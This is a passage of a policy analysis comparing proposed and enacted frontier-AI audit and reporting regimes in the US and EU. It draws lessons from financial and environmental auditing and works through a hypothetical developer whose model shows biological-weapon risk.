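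Auditors do find fault with their clients. Of the 23 second-year reports covered in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 reached a negative overall conclusion. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in presenting them well, but anyone can check its count against the published reports. Auditors were especially critical on concrete duties. For example, 43 per cent of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision.

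Fewer than one in ten opinions on the open-ended duties to assess and reduce systemic risk were negative, and auditors reached no conclusion on these duties for about one platform in six. So auditors who depended on their clients still reported late notifications, but seldom told a client that it had misjudged a serious risk. Auditing an AI developer's handling of biological risk is much closer to judging a risk assessment than to checking whether a notification was late.

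These audits also suggest that more liability may lead auditors to say less without making them more careful. The FRONTIER Act's near-immunity for IVOs would remove that reason to say less, but would also protect careless auditors. A better rule might cap damages and require auditors to state what they found, even when a government is investigating the same matter.

### What changed for company accounts in 2002

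American company auditors largely supervised themselves until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It created a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

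Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

There is some evidence that inspection helped anyway. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries that kept inspectors out, such as China. However, countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

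Inspections have not made financial audits consistently good. The PCAOB reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion on some point in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, financial auditors have had more than twenty years of inspections, and their standards are far more detailed than those of any AI auditor.

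Inspection is a practical option for AI because legislators could add it while still letting companies choose their auditors. Illinois has nobody to inspect auditors. California's agency may investigate complaints about auditors on its registry, but a company that received a lenient report has no reason to complain. Inspectors would need to pick some audits themselves and read the auditor's working papers as well as the final report.

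### A market with a handful of auditors

Frontier AI has very few potential auditors, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and listed companies can choose among several large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six organisations as evaluators in their new programmes, and some cover a single subject. METR and Apollo have each committed six people to one company, so one thorough examination can occupy much of an evaluator's senior staff.

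AI auditors also have few possible clients. If ten companies each paid $1 million a year, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough audit, auditors would earn $10 million a year in total. If three auditors split the work evenly, each would have three or four clients, and losing one would cost an auditor at least a quarter of its audit income. An auditor in that position has a strong reason to keep a client happy even if no payment depends on the audit's result.

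Evaluators have so far found only partial ways round this. METR is a non-profit that relies on donations and took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Donations make it easier to publish bad news about a company, but legally required yearly audits need steadier funding. Faculty's owner, Accenture, can easily afford to lose one audit but has its other business with Anthropic to protect. A fund that all large developers paid into would deal with both problems. It would work best if the fee covered the real cost of an audit, as it did in Gujarat's trial.

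Random assignment would be harder to copy. With three or four qualified bodies, one might have a conflict of interest with the developer and another might lack the right expertise, leaving only one or two to draw from. An official could instead appoint one of the remaining bodies for a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer could not dismiss it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. METR needed return visits to OpenAI, which suggests that auditors need time to learn about AI companies too.

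Compulsory rotation after that term would keep auditors and companies from becoming too close, but it protects independence only if someone other than the company picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports while plants chose the next auditor, and X's change of auditor shows how easily a company can get rid of a critic when it is free to choose. Rotation would also soon exhaust a list of three auditors, so the first laws might do better to rotate the lead assessor within the same organisation.

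People who understand frontier models often learned about them inside the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Miles Brundage, whose group proposed the four assurance levels, both used to work at OpenAI. Banning former employees from auditing would exclude some of the most capable auditors. It is more worrying when auditors go to work for a company they audited, and California dropped its proposed 12-month ban on such moves. Restoring the ban would deter some people from becoming auditors, but they could still join laboratories they had not audited.

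Another problem with New York's law is that it required audits before anyone had agreed how to do them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors of AI companies could start with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a reported test can be reproduced, while experts continue to argue about how hard a biology test should be.

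## The Thune–Klobuchar bill and the audit mandates compared

Under S. 3312, a company would have tested its own system, judged the results and certified to the Commerce Department that the system met the standard. Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act would add an auditor, the EU's code adds outside evaluators, and California and New York require companies to publish safety information. The table compares the committee's 2024 version of S. 3312 with these later regimes and with the 2026 Senate draft, whose text the senators have not published.

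| | S. 3312 | Senate draft of 2026 (as reported, not published) | SB 53 and RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers, and by what test | Mainly deployers, by sensitive use | Developers of the most advanced models; exact test unknown | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in yearly revenue | The same as SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
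| Who does the testing | The company | The company, and government auditors if Commerce sends them | The company | The company | The company; an IVO also assesses the largest | The company and outside evaluators; the Commission may also test |
| Who sees the results | Commerce | Commerce, on request | The public, in redacted summaries; officials see some reports the public doesn't | The same as SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | Commerce, mostly in full; the public, in redacted form | The AI Office; the public sees some summaries |
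| Must an outsider check? | No | Only if Commerce decides to | No | Yes, every year | Yes, every year for large developers; an IVO reports at least every six months on very large ones | Yes for signatories of the code, with two exceptions |
| Who approves the outsider | Nobody | Not applicable to government staff | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce licenses IVOs but not the yearly auditors | Nobody, though the code sets qualifications |
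| What can follow a bad finding | A fine, or a ban after an intentional breach | Government may block release; the company may go to court | A fine if the company broke its framework or misled the public | The same, with higher fines for repeat violations | Published criticism, fines, or suspension if the risk is imminent | New safeguards, restriction or recall, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
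| Effect on state law | No section on it | Blocks state laws on certain risks | Are state laws | Is a state law; accepts an equivalent federal audit | Displaces state rules on audits, incidents and catastrophic-risk transparency | None in the US |

The Senate column is the least certain because much of it comes from Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, which relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source. They described a power to block releases and a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner, who was reviewing the bill, thought a lot of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, and objected that "we can't wait to have an incident and then look back". The bill could have contained both kinds of provision, but Warner's remark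 suggests it may have done less before release than the aides' account implied.

The aides also described a preemption clause limited to "certain risks", such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. It would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on those risks, but not their other AI laws. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly address such risks, so the clause could still have displaced all three.

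### A $2 billion developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion last year and $3.5 billion over three years. It spent $6 billion on AI development over those three years. On 1 March 2029 it finishes training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tests with its filters off suggest the model may help people make biological weapons. The company's programmers use the model for three months, and on 1 June the company releases it with filters in the United States and Europe.

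This comparison assumes that each bill has become law as drafted, that no federal law has displaced the state laws, and that the company has signed the EU code.

Under S. 3312, the company doesn't have to tell anyone about the model in March, because writing software is not one of the bill's sensitive uses.

California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act each require companies to send officials a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. If the company sent its last summaries at the end of February, officials might first read about the biology result at the end of May, a few days before release. The result alone would not require an earlier report, because neither California nor the FRONTIER Act counts an alarming test as an incident.

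Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof in March that the company was taking reasonable care, but only after learning that the model existed. The press accounts mention no routine notice of a new internal model, and no deadline. Klobuchar told Reuters that the agreement she wanted would require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models". That would have closed the gap if the testing had to come before internal use, but she did not specify whether it did.

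The EU's code is the only regime that would definitely require outsiders to evaluate this model before release. The company must confirm its safety framework by 18 May, two weeks before the model goes on sale. It must also finish a full risk assessment and give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. The company could skip the outside evaluation if it made reasonable efforts to find a suitable evaluator and failed. It would struggle to use the exception for models similar to one already judged safe, unless biologists had the same worry about the earlier model.

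The FRONTIER Act would not require a licensed IVO to assess this model, because its developer falls into the middle tier. If the same model belonged to a company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years, an IVO would have to assess it and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, although the danger to the public would be the same. A company that can spend $6 billion on AI can afford an outside test of one model for biological risks, though Congress may have good reasons to spare smaller companies the cost.

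California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all require a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The FRONTIER Act requires the most because the report must include the results of each catastrophic risk assessment and Commerce receives an unredacted copy. In Europe, the company explains its release decision to the AI Office in a model report. S. 3312 requires no report on the model's dangers when a company releases a general chatbot to the public. At most, the company would have to tell users that AI produced what they are reading, and the 2024 version probably limits that rule to platforms that host users' content.

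An Illinois auditor might not look at any of this until the following year. If the company's last audit ended in February 2029, the next might start in early 2030, after the public had been using the model for about eight months. The company would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit could come just as late.

None of the six regimes would require the company to tell the public before 1 June that the model existed. After that, readers of its transparency report could learn that the company had assessed biological risks and whether outsiders took part. They probably wouldn't learn what the model had told the biologists, or that programmers had been using it since March. Under S. 3312 they would learn nothing about either, and the accounts of the Senate draft mention no duty to publish.

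Keeping the model's answers secret makes sense because an attacker could use them, but the dates of internal use wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. If the company had to publish those dates, people could at least ask what precautions it took during those three months.

### The three differences that matter most for S. 3312

S. 3312 differs most from the later audit mandates in that it covers AI systems based on how they are used, lets companies certify their own compliance, and has them report to the Commerce Department instead of the public.

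The bill would have missed the model in the example because it covered systems according to their use. The Future of Life Institute recommended adding advanced general-purpose systems to the definition of a critical-impact system. The 2026 draft reportedly went further, dropping coverage by use and instead applying to models with the most advanced capabilities. Cruz described the legislation as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Gold.

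That change would have brought the dangerous model under the law, but it might also have removed the rules for ordinary software used in sensitive decisions. A landlord's tenant-screening system could harm the people it rejected without being a frontier model. S. 3312 would have required a report on many such systems. Senate aides told Roll Call that the new draft built on the earlier bill, but none of the press accounts mention keeping that reporting requirement.

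Under the bill, a company would still have made the first judgement about its own model, but the commerce secretary could have asked for proof. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), an aide and a lobbyist said the secretary could also have sent government auditors to test products. This would have been a real check on the company's word, but the secretary could have gone years without sending anyone, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year.

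The power to block a release would also have filled a gap in S. 3312, which barred the Secretary from keeping a system off the market because of its risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a power to prohibit systems that posed an unacceptable risk. It also wanted to scale fines to a company's gross receipts and remove the "right to cure", a chance to fix a violation before being punished. The press accounts don't mention either of these.

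S. 3312 is stronger than the later state laws in one respect, because the government would have written the standards. In California and Illinois, companies write their own frameworks, though in Illinois a third party checks whether they follow them. The 2026 draft would have replaced S. 3312's standards with a duty to take reasonable precautions, and Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Such a duty can adapt to new dangers better than a list of tests can, but companies wouldn't have known how much testing was enough until officials or courts had interpreted the duty.

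In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. This would combine the better halves of S. 3312 and the Illinois act. The coalition is right that an auditor should not judge a company only by standards the company wrote. But there is still no agreed test for many of the dangers of frontier AI, so the first government standards would have to leave room for better methods.

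The 2026 draft reportedly kept oversight with the Commerce Department, whose secretary would have received the proof and sent the auditors. Press accounts mention no requirement to publish the auditors' findings. Anthropic's reported request in July for public disclosure also suggests that the draft contained less of it than the company wanted. Warner mentioned incident disclosure but did not specify who would receive it.

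Outsiders can't correct a report they never see, and a commerce secretary serving a president who opposes regulation may choose not to request one. The FRONTIER Act also relies heavily on Commerce, but under it researchers and journalists would at least get redacted copies.

Combined with preemption, the Senate draft could have left officials knowing less about the model in the example than they do now. California's summaries of internal risk and Illinois's audits both cover biological weapons, so the clause on "certain risks" might have stopped both states from enforcing those requirements. Unless the final text had added routine reports to Commerce, officials could have lost the summaries they now receive every three months and gained only a right to ask questions.

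### When reporting, testing and audits help each other

Reporting, government testing and private audits can each supply something the others lack. In the example, officials would learn from a report in March that the company had a model with worrying biology results. Government testers with access to secret research could then judge whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. Later, an auditor could check whether the company had given the testers the right version of the model and put in place the safeguards it had promised them.

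If the company didn't have to report, the testers might not know there was a model to examine. An auditor working alone might confirm that the company followed its framework but be unable to tell whether the biology was dangerous.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October combines all three. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Independent auditors would check before release that developers met the federal safeguards, and developers would have to report serious incidents. The framework would also keep some protection against harmful uses, through human oversight in employment, healthcare and credit and a way to challenge decisions influenced by AI.

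An audit before release would have caught the model in the example earlier than Illinois's yearly audit, though still after three months of internal use. But a moderately thorough audit takes months, and companies update their models every few weeks. Cantwell's plan would probably need one full audit of the company and shorter checks of each new model, or auditors would spend most of their time repeating work on minor updates.

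Under Anthropic's October draft, a private evaluator's warning could lead to a court-ordered suspension. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers would have to maintain safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. The whistleblower rule could improve the audits, since an employee may know which records an auditor should ask for.

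Examiners duplicate work when they put the same questions to the same model. If a developer asks 300 independent questions and gets only safe answers, that suggests a failure rate of no more than about 1 per cent (3 divided by 300). If government testers and an auditor each ask 300 different questions and also get only safe answers, the limit falls to about a third of 1 per cent (3 divided by 900). If they reuse the developer's questions, they learn little new about the model. They can confirm whether the developer reported its score honestly, but an auditor can usually check that with a sample of the questions.

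Some repetition is worthwhile, as the back-checks in Gujarat showed. A government tester could likewise repeat some of an AI auditor's tests, without announcing in advance which ones. Repeating every test would be wasteful, especially while so few people can do this work.

Senate negotiators were arguing over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. They could split the tests between the two sides, and there is already some agreement on a role for private auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits, and that he expected that part of the debate to move quickly.

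Companies have a fair complaint about duplicate paperwork. If Trahan's planned federal floor left the state laws in place, one serious incident could require a report to California within 15 days and to New York and the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A company selling in Europe might also have to report it to the EU's AI Office. Officials could agree on a common form and accept one another's reports. Illinois already plans to accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent audits. This would spare companies a second audit, and the state could still require one if Congress later weakened the federal rules.
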